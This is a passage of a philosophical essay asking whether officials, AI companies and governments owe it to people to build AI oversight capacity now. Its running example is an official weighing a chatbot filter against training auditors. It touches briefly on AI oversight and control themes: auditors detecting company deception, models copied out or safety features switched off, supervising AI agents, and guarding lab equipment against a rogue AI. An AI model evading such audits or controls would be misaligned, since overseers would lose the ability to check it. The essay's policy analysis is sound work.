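How she would learn also matters. According to Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. By waiting, the official can learn whether the system is coming, but not whether her methods work, because somebody has to build some of them and try them out. If every ministry waits, none will find out. So even an official with good reason to put off the full training programme has a reason to start a small one.

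### Planning for the worst

Some people would rather not use probabilities when so much is at stake. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, seems to support having the auditors, since their job is to prevent the worst outcome.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, gives the official no reason to prefer either option if both the filter and the auditors' methods might fail. Suppose the patients suffer 10 units of harm without a working filter, and the later system causes 200 units without working oversight. If she buys the filter, the worst outcome is that it fails and the system arrives, for a total of 210. If she trains the auditors, the worst outcome is also 210, because their methods may fail while the patients have no filter. If the filter were certain to work, its worst case would improve to 200, and maximin would favor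 buying it.

Maximin favours training the auditors only if they are certain to succeed. The worst outcome of training them would then be 10, so she should train them even if the system had only a one in a million chance of arriving. People who want to prepare for the worst, whatever the odds, are therefore assuming that their preparations will work, which nobody can guarantee here.

Another rule that needs no probabilities is to minimise the most one could regret. If she trains the auditors, she can regret at most the 10 units of harm that the filter would have averted. If she buys the filter, she could regret 200. This rule favours the auditors, but it would even if their chance of success were one in a million, and that choice would be very hard to justify to the patients. She is probably better off using rough probabilities than none.

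### From a better bet to a duty

So far the argument shows at most that training the auditors is a slightly better bet. People often pass up slightly better bets, usually without wronging anybody. Something has to explain why this bet is different, and moral theories disagree about what it is.

For a strict consequentialist, there is no difference. On this view, the right action is the one with the best expected result, and every other action is wrong. Since 12 is more than 9, the official must train the auditors. But this duty depends on the numbers and has no particular connection with oversight. If she could pay for a vaccine programme worth 13 instead, she would have to do that.

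Other consequentialists ask which general rule would have the best results if officials followed it. One candidate is that every ministry should spend a share of its budget on capacity that takes years to build. Ministries following this rule would make many bets, and a few large successes might make up for all the failures. No single official could escape the duty by lowering each of her estimates by a tenth. The reasoning is weaker if all the bets could fail for the same reason. For example, every ministry's auditors will fail if methods from today's systems never carry over to more capable ones.

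In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualists usually compare one person's objection with another's instead of adding up everybody's harms, so the figures of 10 and 200 don't decide whose objection is stronger. The filter gives each patient a 0.9 chance of escaping harm, while the auditors give each person threatened by the later system a 0.06 chance. If an objection weakens in proportion to the chance of help, the people threatened later have the stronger objection only if each would suffer more than fifteen times as much as a patient. Being killed by the later system might be that much worse than a month on the wrong medicine. But if the bad advice is also killing people, the patients' objection is stronger, however many people the later system threatens.

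Some contractualists refuse to discount objections for improbability, because if the system arrives, somebody will suffer the whole harm, however unlikely it once looked. On this view, the case for the auditors is much stronger.

Even those who do discount can object to never preparing. If every official always puts the present first, people who need oversight later will have no way of getting it in time. If officials must set aside a modest share for preparation, each present person loses fairly little. So the people who will need the oversight could reasonably reject a principle that lets officials never prepare. Like Kant's duty to help others, the resulting duty leaves some choice about when to act. The official may buy the filter this year, but the ministry may not buy a filter every year and never train anyone. This duty is owed to the people who will need the oversight, and it seems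 easier to defend than a duty to choose the auditors in one particular budget.

A defender of justice between generations reaches a similar conclusion. Gilabert answers Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead" by saying that future generations will be born and "we owe them something". John Rawls thought that each generation should save for the next, and that what it passes on includes just institutions as well as wealth. People alive today didn't set up most of the courts and food inspectorates that protect them. If they add nothing when a new danger appears, they take more than they give.

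This argument doesn't depend on whether 12 is more than 9, but it doesn't settle how much a generation should pass on or in what form. The official could say that clean air and good schools are also a fair inheritance. Later generations may also be richer and have better tools, so they may need less help. But money won't give them back the years they would have needed for training, so the argument is strongest for things that take a long time to build.

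The word "generation" also fits the case only loosely. If the system arrives in ten years, most of the people it threatens are alive now, and some of them are the official's patients. She would partly be asking people to accept worse protection now in return for better protection later, which is easier to justify than asking them to give up protection for the sake of strangers. But patients whom the bad advice kills in the meantime would get nothing in return.

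### Calls to build such capacity for AI

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists technical problems that researchers need to solve before governments and others can govern AI well. It groups them by six abilities, such as assessing AI systems, getting access to them and verifying developers' claims, and by whether each applies to data, computing hardware, models or the use of finished systems. For instance, nobody knows whether current watermarks, the hidden signals that mark content as made by AI, are good enough for what policymakers want or will survive improvements in AI. A government that builds its rules around watermarks has to worry about whether they will work, much as the official does about her auditors' methods.

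Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether the governance proposals they discuss are desirable or effective, or on whether anyone can solve the problems. They argue that progress would make AI governance more robust overall. In their policy brief, they recommend funding this research and having policymakers work more closely with technical experts. They also recommend that government AI safety institutes do more of the research themselves, beyond testing models, and that international summits give it attention. A government that ignored this policy advice would, in their view, be making a mistake, but they don't say that it would be wronging anyone.

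They also warn that some of the tools could do harm. Hardware that lets a government see what the largest AI developers are doing might also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. The official's calculation left out this harm. If she expected misuse to do more than 3 units of harm, the calculation would favor the filter over the auditors. A check that doesn't work but that people trust could also do harm, which is one argument for restraint.

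Brundage and colleagues are more insistent, concluding that "the time to invest in frontier AI auditing is today". At the highest of their four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out that a company had deceived them about anything important. That is hard when someone could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small change. They want research and pilots now so that the higher levels are ready when needed. They also repeat the argument about lead time, saying that anyone who expects AI to advance faster should want outside assessment to improve faster too.

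Brundage and colleagues argue mainly that audits would make AI safer and more secure, and would let investors and customers use it with more confidence. Those are good reasons for a policy, but someone could accept them and still think that a funder who spends the money elsewhere is unwise but does no wrong. A duty follows only if one adds a moral premise, such as the contractualist's or Rawls's. Brundage and colleagues come closer to supplying one when they call it "appropriate" for the leading companies to run the first pilots, on the grounds that those companies will build the most dangerous systems before anyone else does.

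## The view that those who create the risk or hold office owe it

Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to go first with audits because those companies will build the most dangerous systems. That reason doesn't depend on how much good an audit would do. A quarry owner who blasts rock beside a road has to post lookouts before he lights the fuse. He can't skip this because the lookouts' wages would save more lives at a hospital, or wait to see whether anyone comes along the road. Because he is putting other people in danger, he mustn't blast without the means to keep them safe.

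People can owe something similar because of their job. A lifeguard didn't put the swimmers in the water, but he is failing at his job if he can't swim, even when nobody needs rescuing.

On this view, those who create the risk from AI and those whose office is to control it owe the capacity to oversee it. Similarly, a lifeguard who can't swim has a duty to learn because he already holds the job, not for the sake of some better future. Learning would expand what he can do, as fulfilling a dynamic duty would, but in Gilabert's terms it is part of fulfilling a standard duty.

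For companies, this also closes the gap between the official and her successor. A company that cannot oversee a system it has built can still choose not to run it, so it can always do what it ought to do. A ministry does not have that option, because other people build the systems.

The size of the risk still matters on this view. An empty track doesn't need fifty lookouts, so somebody has to estimate how dangerous a future system might be. In the official's calculation, the methods had only a 30 per cent chance of working, which made the auditors a worse use of money, but here the same figure gives a company that wants to run the system a reason not to.

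### Oversight as part of a role

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research group leader who lets an AI agent handle her professional correspondence. The agent processes dozens of items an hour, answering routine messages, arranging meetings and turning down minor requests. She gains little from the agent if she approves every message, but she may notice harm too late if she only looks at the overall pattern now and then.

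They answer that she should do much of the overseeing before the agent starts. She sets out the agent's purpose, what it may do without asking, which considerations matter and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reads the record and revises her instructions. She might find, for example, that the agent has spent a week turning down students who wanted supervision, because she never wrote down that mentoring mattered to her.

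Baum and colleagues argue that the group leader's role already obliges her to oversee her AI agent in advance. Roles bring obligations to guard against particular harms, as a driver must guard against collisions and a surgeon against injuries during an operation. Someone running an AI agent guards against harm by writing, checking and revising its instructions. The group leader's instructions spell out what her own role requires, such as keeping colleagues' unpublished work confidential. She doesn't meet her obligation if she oversees the agent only perfunctorily, and if nobody can make it possible to oversee the agent, she has to put off using it.

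The doubtful step is the claim about what counts as guarding against harm. Someone who reads the record may be unable to tell whether the agent behaved well, and would then need training, better tools or help from someone who knows more. Baum and colleagues accept that overseers need time and institutional support, and that people affected by the agent need the standing and resources to challenge it, but they treat these as preconditions that their account doesn't secure. These preconditions are much of what the official would be paying for, so the argument relies on oversight capacity without settling who has to build it.

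They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say it would need further work before it applied to an institution. The ministry is an institution, and it doesn't run the system it worries about. The idea that a role brings obligations to guard against harm still applies. But the ministry can't fulfil its obligations by writing instructions for another organisation's system; it needs inspectors and a right to examine the system. Unlike the group leader, who already has her agent, it must also prepare years ahead for a system nobody has seen.

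Their account of who must answer for harm is more useful to the ministry. Suppose the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the group leader has nothing to answer for, because she had no chance at the time to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. She therefore owes the colleague an account of what she did, but she may not deserve blame, since she may be able to justify her precautions or excuse a gap in them. If the maker sold her an agent whose records nobody can read, the maker must answer too, but that doesn't reduce what she owes.

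If this also holds for institutions, the official's successor may be blameless for having no auditors, but the people the system harms can still demand an explanation from the ministry, because it had years to take precautions.

### A duty to be able to know

Baum and colleagues start from a role that somebody already occupies. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that AI companies take on such a role through the products they design. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, undertakes to look after the interests of someone who can't adequately protect himself, and uses her own judgement in doing so. Lange thinks companies that host AI assistants are fiduciaries for people who use the assistants for months. The company controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users can't inspect either. An assistant built for advice or companionship also presents itself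 as acting for the user, which Lange counts as an undertaking by the company.

He derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of care includes an obligation to "develop and maintain the knowledge and capacity" to see when action is needed. In one of his examples, a user slides into delusions over several weeks while the assistant keeps agreeing with him. Each answer may look harmless to the user, but the company could find the pattern in data from many conversations. If it could find such patterns and doesn't look, it has already breached the duty, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. This holds even if all its decisions turned out to be right.

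The company only has to do what is reasonable, but in Lange's view it can't decide alone what that is. If it claims that monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers must be able to examine its cost models and publish what they find. It also may not design the assistant so that nobody can detect harm and then plead ignorance. A design that protects users' privacy can limit what the company has to know, but only if privacy is the real reason for it.

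This is the clearest case so far of a duty to have capacity, because the company owes it to particular people and nobody has to show that it is the best use of the money. But on Lange's account, companies owe this duty only to their regular users, so it doesn't protect a stranger whom someone attacks using the company's system. He also leaves aside models that people download and run themselves. And the duty grows with users' reliance on a system, which is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. A company owes more care when it offers a companion chatbot than when it offers a productivity assistant, but a system that helps one customer plan a cyberattack in an afternoon may create no fiduciary relationship at all.

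Lawyers also disagree about the basis of such duties. Lange mentions Easterbrook and Fischel's view that fiduciary duties are only the contract terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, companies might be able to avoid some of these duties by writing different terms. Lange doesn't try to settle the dispute, but he holds that under fiduciary doctrine, an undertaking made through a product's design typically binds the company even if its contract disclaims it. On either view, the duty to users doesn't extend very far into the future, only as far as the company's own plans. A company that plans to release a more capable assistant next year will need monitoring that works on it by then.

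A ministry also exercises judgement on behalf of people who can't protect themselves, though Lange doesn't discuss governments. If the comparison is fair, a ministry where nobody can tell whether an AI system is dangerous is already at fault, even in a year without accidents. That supports finding out whether the methods work before paying for the whole training programme. It doesn't show that the auditors should come before the filter, because the ministry's duties also include protecting the patients.

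### What different people owe

An AI company creates the risk and holds most of the records needed to control it, so it owes the most. It has to build systems that people can inspect, employ staff to look for harm, and let outsiders check their work, and it shouldn't run the system if it can't pay for all this.

But "the company" is a group, and philosophers disagree about which groups can have duties. In *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of *Group Duties*, Collins (2019) says that a group can have duties of its own if its members are united under a rational decision-making procedure that can take account of moral considerations. The United Kingdom is such a group, since its procedures produce laws and give people roles in carrying them out. Companies and legislatures seem to qualify too. When such a group has a duty, each member has a duty to act within her role with the aim of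 getting the group to fulfil it. A review of the book gives the example of a group rescuing a drowning person, in which a poor swimmer might have the job of calling the emergency services.

A legislature can give auditors a right of access, pay for their training and punish companies that obstruct them. It owes this because protecting the public is part of its office, and perhaps also because it has subsidised the companies that create the risk. No single legislator can pass a law, so each has a duty only to propose it, argue for it or vote for it. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins extends duties of membership to the citizens of rich and powerful states, who ought to help their state do more of what it should.

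A technical institute can develop tests and train people to run them, but it can't give itself the legal right to examine a company's models. It owes competent work on the tasks its government has set. It also has a duty to tell ministers plainly if its tests don't work on a new kind of system, because they can't fix a problem they don't know about.

On this view, a researcher with no power to deploy AI owes much less. If she works for an AI company, she has a duty as a member, which might mean reporting a flaw to someone who can stop a release. If she publishes work that makes AI more capable, she contributes to the risk, although other people decide how to use her work. A researcher who does neither has no special duty to study verification.

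### When a joint duty begins

No company or government acting alone can make advanced AI open to inspection everywhere, and the world's governments have no common procedure that could bind them all. Collins thinks that a group without such a procedure can't have a duty, but that each member may have a duty to respond to the others with a view to getting the result or forming a group that can. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, she calls a duty to take steps towards forming such a group a "collectivisation duty". Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, thinks that loose groups can have obligations if their members ought to be ready to do their part and that readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. The dispute makes little practical difference to a government deciding whether to invite others to set up a shared inspectorate.

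A more important question is when the duty starts. Frank Hindriks asks this about climate change in *When to Start Saving the Planet?* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*, 2023). If a person had a duty to prevent only the harms within her own control, hardly anyone would have to cut emissions. Other philosophers say the duty begins once enough people are willing to join in. Hindriks thinks this is too late. A baker with a tight deadline should start a wedding cake before the figure for the top arrives, or she won't finish in time. Likewise, governments that wait for a treaty before training inspectors may have nobody to send when the treaty comes into force.

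Hindriks holds that a person with no excuse must act if doing so would raise the chance of preventing the harm by enough and make the overall chance high enough, and she has adequate reason to believe both. What counts as enough depends on how bad the harm is and how much acting would demand of her. Strangers helping to look for a child's lost teddy bear may stop once they are unlikely to find it, but if the child herself is missing, even a small chance of finding her is a reason to keep looking.

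Joint duties depend on the odds that others will cooperate, even if a company's duty to control its own systems doesn't. Hindriks concludes that governments don't have even a conditional duty to take part if the chance of getting enough of them to cooperate is too low. But a government can often improve those odds by going first. Hindriks imagines a man at a party who urges the other guests to stop driving gas-guzzling cars for fun, although he arrived in an SUV and won't give it up until they do. An AI company that calls for compulsory audits but won't let auditors in has the same problem.

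### When others don't do their share

Some of those who ought to pay will probably refuse. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley describes six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom could save two children easily and three at most. Two of the swimmers, Smith and Jones, do nothing. The other saves two children and can still save a third.

Liam Murphy, a philosopher of law, holds that the swimmer who helps has to do no more than she would if everyone helped. Finley thinks she must save the third child, though he doesn't try to say how much extra work people owe in general. He adds that Smith and Jones wrong her as well as the children. Each could point out that his help alone would not have reduced her work, since two swimmers would still have had to save three children each. Finley still holds each partly responsible, because their failures together created the extra burden.

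The companies whose chatbots give bad medical advice owe their users a fix, and the companies that build later systems owe the means of checking them. If they all did their share, the official might not have to choose between the filter and the auditors. They have left their costs to her, and she and her patients can both complain about that. The complaint doesn't settle which project she should fund, but it gives the government a reason to recover the money from the companies, for example through a levy.

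Any swimmer in the pond example can save any child, but a conscientious company can't inspect a rival's closed model without a legal right of access. Much of the extra work therefore falls to governments.

### Duties that governments have written down

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and organisations that use it must assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills, as Baum and colleagues explain. Each side therefore has to pay for a different part of the capacity. An organisation that substantially modifies a system can also take on the maker's duties, though it is unclear whether writing detailed instructions for an AI agent would count as a substantial modification. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital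 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are further along. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate these models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access to the source code. For this it needs its own skilled staff or hired experts, presumably at public expense.

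In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits from 2028. That start date works somewhat like Silva's sunrise law, since it gives audit firms time to hire and train first. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November 2026. Registering costs developers little, and the state needs to know which companies exist before it can oversee them. The Act also requires large developers to prepare safety plans and report serious incidents at their own expense.

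California legislators have worked on two bills that deal more directly with the supply of auditors. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI systems. AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors, who would pay a fee to enrol.

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The companies would presumably pay for these themselves, but a company could break its promise and stop paying without breaking the law.

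If the duty comes from creating the risk, the developers should pay for audits, but that doesn't mean they should choose the auditors. To avoid a repeat of Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron, a government could collect the money and appoint the auditors itself. Requiring audits also doesn't train anyone to carry them out, so if there are too few competent auditors in 2028, some companies won't be able to meet Illinois's requirement.

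### Bystanders

On this view, people who neither create the risk nor hold a relevant office seem to owe nothing. But a mathematician who has never worked on AI might be very good at designing verification methods, and a rich country without AI developers could pay for many auditors. It would be strange if neither had any reason to help.

The country is more involved than it looks. Its hospitals and tax offices may use AI agents, and whoever runs those agents has the duty Baum and colleagues describe. Its government is also responsible for protecting its population, wherever the danger comes from. It may have little power over a foreign company, but it could join other governments that want access. Thomas Pogge similarly argues that affluent countries help to cause global poverty.

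In *Justice and Beneficence*, Gilabert argues that justice can require people to give others access to important goods those others are entitled to, even without having deprived them of the goods. On his account, a government may tax Warren Buffett to pay for poor children's schooling without first showing that he made them poor. He also thinks that where a society is too poor or corrupt to end poverty, its members ought to improve its institutions and richer societies ought to help. If people are entitled to protection from AI that nobody can check, bystanders such as the mathematician might owe a reasonable share of the cost.

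But this duty comes from what people are entitled to and what others can do for them, not from creating a risk or holding an office. Finley's swimmers have to help the children, even though they didn't push them into the water, because they can do so without an unreasonable burden. Anyone who thinks the mathematician should make up for what the companies have failed to do must also appeal to this kind of duty, and it may require her to first help people who need rescuing today.

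## The view that present people come first

Some of the official's patients will take the wrong dose this year because of a chatbot's advice, and she can pay for a filter that would prevent it. On the view that present people come first, she does nothing wrong by buying the filter. Training auditors for systems that may never arrive would be more like the soldier's act with the grenade, which people may admire but nobody can demand while the benefits of the training are speculative.

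### The claims of people harmed now

Suppose a flood has left a family on a roof, and the harbour master has fuel for one boat trip. He saves it in case a worse flood comes next month. Even if he is right about the odds, the family can complain that they needed the boat and he kept it in the harbour. If he rescues them, nobody can yet make that complaint about next month's flood, because it may never happen. The patients seem to be in the family's position, while the people her auditors might protect will need protection only if a dangerous AI system arrives.

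This argument gives priority to a need that already exists over one that may never arise. It doesn't assume that future people matter less, which is a separate dispute.

But the filter's beneficiaries are less like the family than they seem. Nobody knows which patients will ask a chatbot about their medicine in November, and some of them aren't ill yet. The filter also protects people from harm that hasn't reached them. If only people already in danger had claims, nobody would have to put fire exits in a new theatre. So the two groups differ mainly in how likely they are to need help, which is a matter of degree. That gives the official a reason to favour the patients in most years, but not to ignore everyone else. Patients who have already followed bad advice do have the same kind of claim as the family, but a doctor would help them more than the filter would.

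Some critics also complain that work on hypothetical dangers draws attention away from present ones. The philosopher Seth Lazar notes that people said the same about nanotechnology two decades ago, and in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) he calls the complaint "wrong on every level". He argues that whether concern about one problem takes attention from another is an empirical question, and that future harms might prove more serious than present ones. That is a good answer about attention, but it doesn't help the official, because she has one budget and training the auditors means the patients lose the filter.

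Present needs also tend to get priority even when nobody makes a moral argument for it. Patients, for example, have doctors and newspapers to speak for them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that preparedness for AI failures is a public good. It benefits many people, but only a few have to slow down or pay for standby capacity, so those few spend too little on it. This is a reason to worry about a rule that always puts the present first, though a society can underfund something without wronging anyone.

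### Forecasts that fail

Lazar defends ethical work on technology that doesn't exist yet, but acknowledges its poor record. Some people predicted that AI-generated text would destroy democratic institutions by itself, and others that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap everyone in echo chambers. The truth has proved much more complicated. He blames technological determinism, the assumption that one can predict a technology's effects on a society from the technology alone. If forecasts are this poor, it is hard to see how the official could owe anyone preparations based on them.

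Opinion about AI also shifts on very little evidence. Interest in an essay sceptical of rapid change surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same writers, asks how reliable people's evidence can be if one product changes their minds. The same question applies to anyone frightened by an impressive release.

Lazar replies that some harms arrive faster than anyone can devise a remedy, so somebody has to look ahead. His example is discrimination by machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. The actual harm has been smaller than a reader of the research might have feared, and he credits the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. It is difficult to show how much harm there would have been without them. Lazar also says that they intervened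 beforehand "or at least early", so the example supports work on systems that already exist in some form more than work on systems nobody has built.

Lazar thinks looking ahead is especially worthwhile under four conditions: progress is rapid, research may reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence which one occurs. The second condition is the most disputed. New technologies have often taken a long time to become useful products, and a similar delay with AI would give the official time to wait. He answers that AI companies can deliver a new model to an enormous number of people with a software update.

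He also thinks people should limit their predictions to a "technological horizon", the possible worlds they can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Within it, they can ask which features of a plausible future system would make harm more likely, without predicting how everything will turn out. The official could ask what an inspector would need if systems much like today's became better at hiding what they had done, even if she doesn't know whether a dangerous system will arrive in ten years.

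Lazar thinks speculating beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy and that people do better to gather evidence first. He suspects that even AI capable of transforming every part of society falls within the horizon, because such AI will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies, though he admits that reasonable experts disagree. The objection that forecasts are unreliable is therefore much stronger against preparing for a completely unfamiliar kind of AI than against preparing for the next few versions of current systems.

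Letting uncertainty cancel the duty altogether is also dangerous. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which a group had to invest enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When players were unsure where the threshold lay or what would happen if they crossed it, investment collapsed even among people who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. Ministries could likewise underinvest in AI oversight if they all wait for better forecasts.

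### Numbers with little behind them

The official calculated a value of 12 for the auditors and 9 for the filter, but slightly lower guesses would have put the filter ahead. A defender of the patients can fairly ask why anyone should lose a real safeguard because of such uncertain estimates.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. In simple cases, the unknown effects cancel out when one estimates which act is better. Helping an old woman across the road changes who meets whom, and might lead through a long chain of accidents to a dictator in the next century, but not helping her might do so just as easily. Greaves thinks these cases are harmless. In complex cases, people have particular reasons to expect good long-run effects and particular reasons to expect bad ones. These reasons don't cancel out, because they are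 of different kinds and there is no clear way to weigh them.

Greaves suggests that in complex cases a rational person may need a set of probability estimates instead of one. The official's set would include some estimates that favour the auditors and others that favour the filter. The rule she adopts determines what she may do. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every estimate, so she may choose either. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any estimate, so neither is permissible. On a third rule, there is no settled fact about whether either is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable.

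Only the liberal rule clearly permits the official to buy the filter, and it also permits her to choose the auditors. So it supports the claim that she doesn't owe the training, but not the claim that patients come first.

Greaves's main example weakens that second claim, because it concerns present aid. Charity evaluators can estimate how many children's lives a malaria net programme saves, but they can't say with any confidence how it affects population size over several generations, or whether it leads governments to neglect their own health services. A medical filter's wider effects are similarly uncertain, since it might block good advice to people who can't afford a doctor, or make everyone trust chatbots more than they should. Greaves adds that government decisions about health spending and ordinary choices, such as which job to take, involve the same uncertainty, and most people live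 with it. The filter still has the advantage that its immediate effects can be measured, while even the auditors' immediate usefulness is a guess.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, gives a reason to discount guesses of this kind. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad borrows a formula from economics for someone who starts out thinking a project is as likely to do harm as good and then receives an uncertain forecast of its value. She should multiply the forecast by

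D = 1 / (1 + e/s)

where e is the variance of the forecast's error and s is the variance of her original beliefs about the project's value. Suppose that for the auditors e and s are equal. Then D is 0.5, and their value falls from 12 to 6. If e is only a quarter of s for the filter, D is 0.8 and the filter is worth 7.2. The better-tested project wins, although its forecast was lower.

The formula shows why weak evidence should count for less, but the official still has to guess how weak the evidence is. She also has some basis for judging whether inspection does good, since people have inspected boilers and medicines for a long time.

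Thorstad himself argues against the idea that the best thing people can do now is very often whatever is best for the distant future. He points out that many large events leave surprisingly little trace. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. He knows of no studies, outside narrow scientific fields, that test forecasts of value over centuries, and the few studies of 20- to 30-year forecasts give mixed results. But he accepts that some preparation for remote dangers may be an excellent use of money. An American programme, for example, spent 70 million dollars to map about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Astronomers have good data and a good record of prediction, and they knew what to build.

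Thorstad argues that AI offers much less evidence and that attempts to make it safer can backfire. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, put at least 30 million dollars into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more cautious. He thinks they may have helped fund a company that will develop dangerous systems. The official's auditors could disappoint her in a similar way if AI companies hired them to build products. Thorstad's doubts about forecasting centuries ahead don't apply to a system that may arrive in ten years, but his points about limited evidence and backfiring do.

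She could also rely less on probabilities. Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which planners test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for strategies that do tolerably well in most of them. This method would count against auditors who can examine only one imagined kind of AI, and would favour anything that helps the patients now and is still useful if the dangerous system comes.

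### A duty without a limit

If a merely possible need can create a duty, the official also has a duty to prepare for solar storms, volcanic winters, engineered plagues and much else, and each could use up her budget. Thorstad describes how such reasoning might extend to everyday choices. If preventing human extinction is astronomically valuable, it may be best to buy a cheaper breakfast cereal and give the savings to an organisation that works on extinction risks.

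Defenders of preparation don't have to go that far. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) explain that the standard case for protecting the far future concerns a small set of risks, a small set of choices and the value of doing more at present levels of effort. A ministry's first ten auditors probably matter more than its second hundred, so even a strong case for hiring the first ten may not justify hiring many more. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that common estimates of the value of reducing such risks are much too high, partly because they ignore other dangers, and saving humanity from one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow.

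Present needs have no natural limit either. The official could spend everything she has on today's patients and still leave some without help. She still owes those patients something, so the number of possible disasters doesn't show that she owes no preparation. In both cases, her duty is limited by how much people can reasonably demand of her. She still has to choose among dangers, and Lazar's four conditions could help. Volcanoes, unlike AI systems, don't improve every few months, and people can do little to stop them erupting. But he offers the conditions as a guide to when foresight is useful, and foresight can be useful without being a duty.

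### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the sceptical essay that drew so much interest after GPT-5, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control. Narayanan's slides on the essay separate the invention of a method, such as a language model, from its use in a product, such as a code editor, and from the spread of that product among people who change how they work. There is a large gap between models and products, and the last stage can be slow even when the first is fast. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the official will probably have more warning than people who expect a sudden leap in AI's effects on the world would predict.

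They call this the median outcome and give no probability for it. They also argue that governments shouldn't base policy on other people's probability estimates for AI catastrophes. An insurer sets premiums from records of many past accidents, but nobody has comparable records for such catastrophes, as Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains in its summary of the essay.

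Narayanan and Kapoor doubt many of the forecasts that make other people want trained auditors. They still want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience, which means being able to limit the damage from catastrophes and recover. Their summary lists four kinds of resilience measure: those that protect democratic institutions, those that are useful whatever AI turns out to be like, those that make sense only if AI stays under human control, and those that build the technical and policy capabilities that effective defences will need. Trained auditors would seem to belong to the last kind, so the official would have some reason to consider them as well as the filter.

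Their 2026 update, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues against trying to keep advanced AI from other countries as governments do with nuclear weapons, because building AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and rival states can catch up with the best systems within months. It is more favorable to voluntary evaluations before release, which could give defenders more time to prepare if they are done well. That requires competent evaluators, and someone has to train them.

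People who are much more worried often ask for similar measures. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes a view that compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology and also calls for independent audits and incident reporting. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends monitoring bioengineering equipment to make it harder for a rogue AI to create a pathogen. The same monitoring would hinder terrorists, which is a good reason to have it even if no AI ever goes rogue. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that IFP, a think tank, has published 23 policy ideas for the further automation of AI research and calls them "low-regret".

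The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to train evaluators than about how fast to do it and what else to do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, holds that the urgency of better governance and technical safety work "cannot be overstated". An official who accepts the reply will want a much larger programme, and sooner, but neither side gives her a reason to have no auditors.

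### Tools for now and tools for later

The official has to choose between patients and preparation because the example allows only two projects. Outside the example, some spending helps with both. If hospitals report bad answers from chatbots, the makers can correct them this month, and the same reports will later help people see how failures start. Mengesha notes that databases of incidents and near misses help planners choose which scenarios to prepare for.

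Giving evaluators access to models can also serve both present and future people. With a legal right to examine models before release, evaluators could find dangerous medical advice in this year's chatbot and later examine its successor. Auditors who train by examining medical chatbots can protect some patients while they learn. It is uncertain how much of what they learn will carry over to more capable systems, but even if little does, their work will have helped some patients.

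If present people come first, verification of treaties that nobody has signed is the kind of preparation most likely to have to wait. There is no international limit on training, so a way to check that developers keep to one doesn't benefit any patient today. Some of the techniques can also help enforce today's export rules, but a method for proving that a developer has declared all its computing will have few users until governments reach an agreement that it can verify.

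Even the shared tools compete with the filter to some extent, since trainee auditors would probably protect fewer patients this year than a filter that already works. Someone who puts these patients first can accept some loss of protection because the training does them some good now, but may still refuse to pay for a verification laboratory while people are being hurt.

### A duty with room to choose

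In the most moderate form of the view, people owe some preparation but may decide when and how much to prepare. The official may buy the filter this year. If there is an epidemic next year, the ministry may put off the auditors again.

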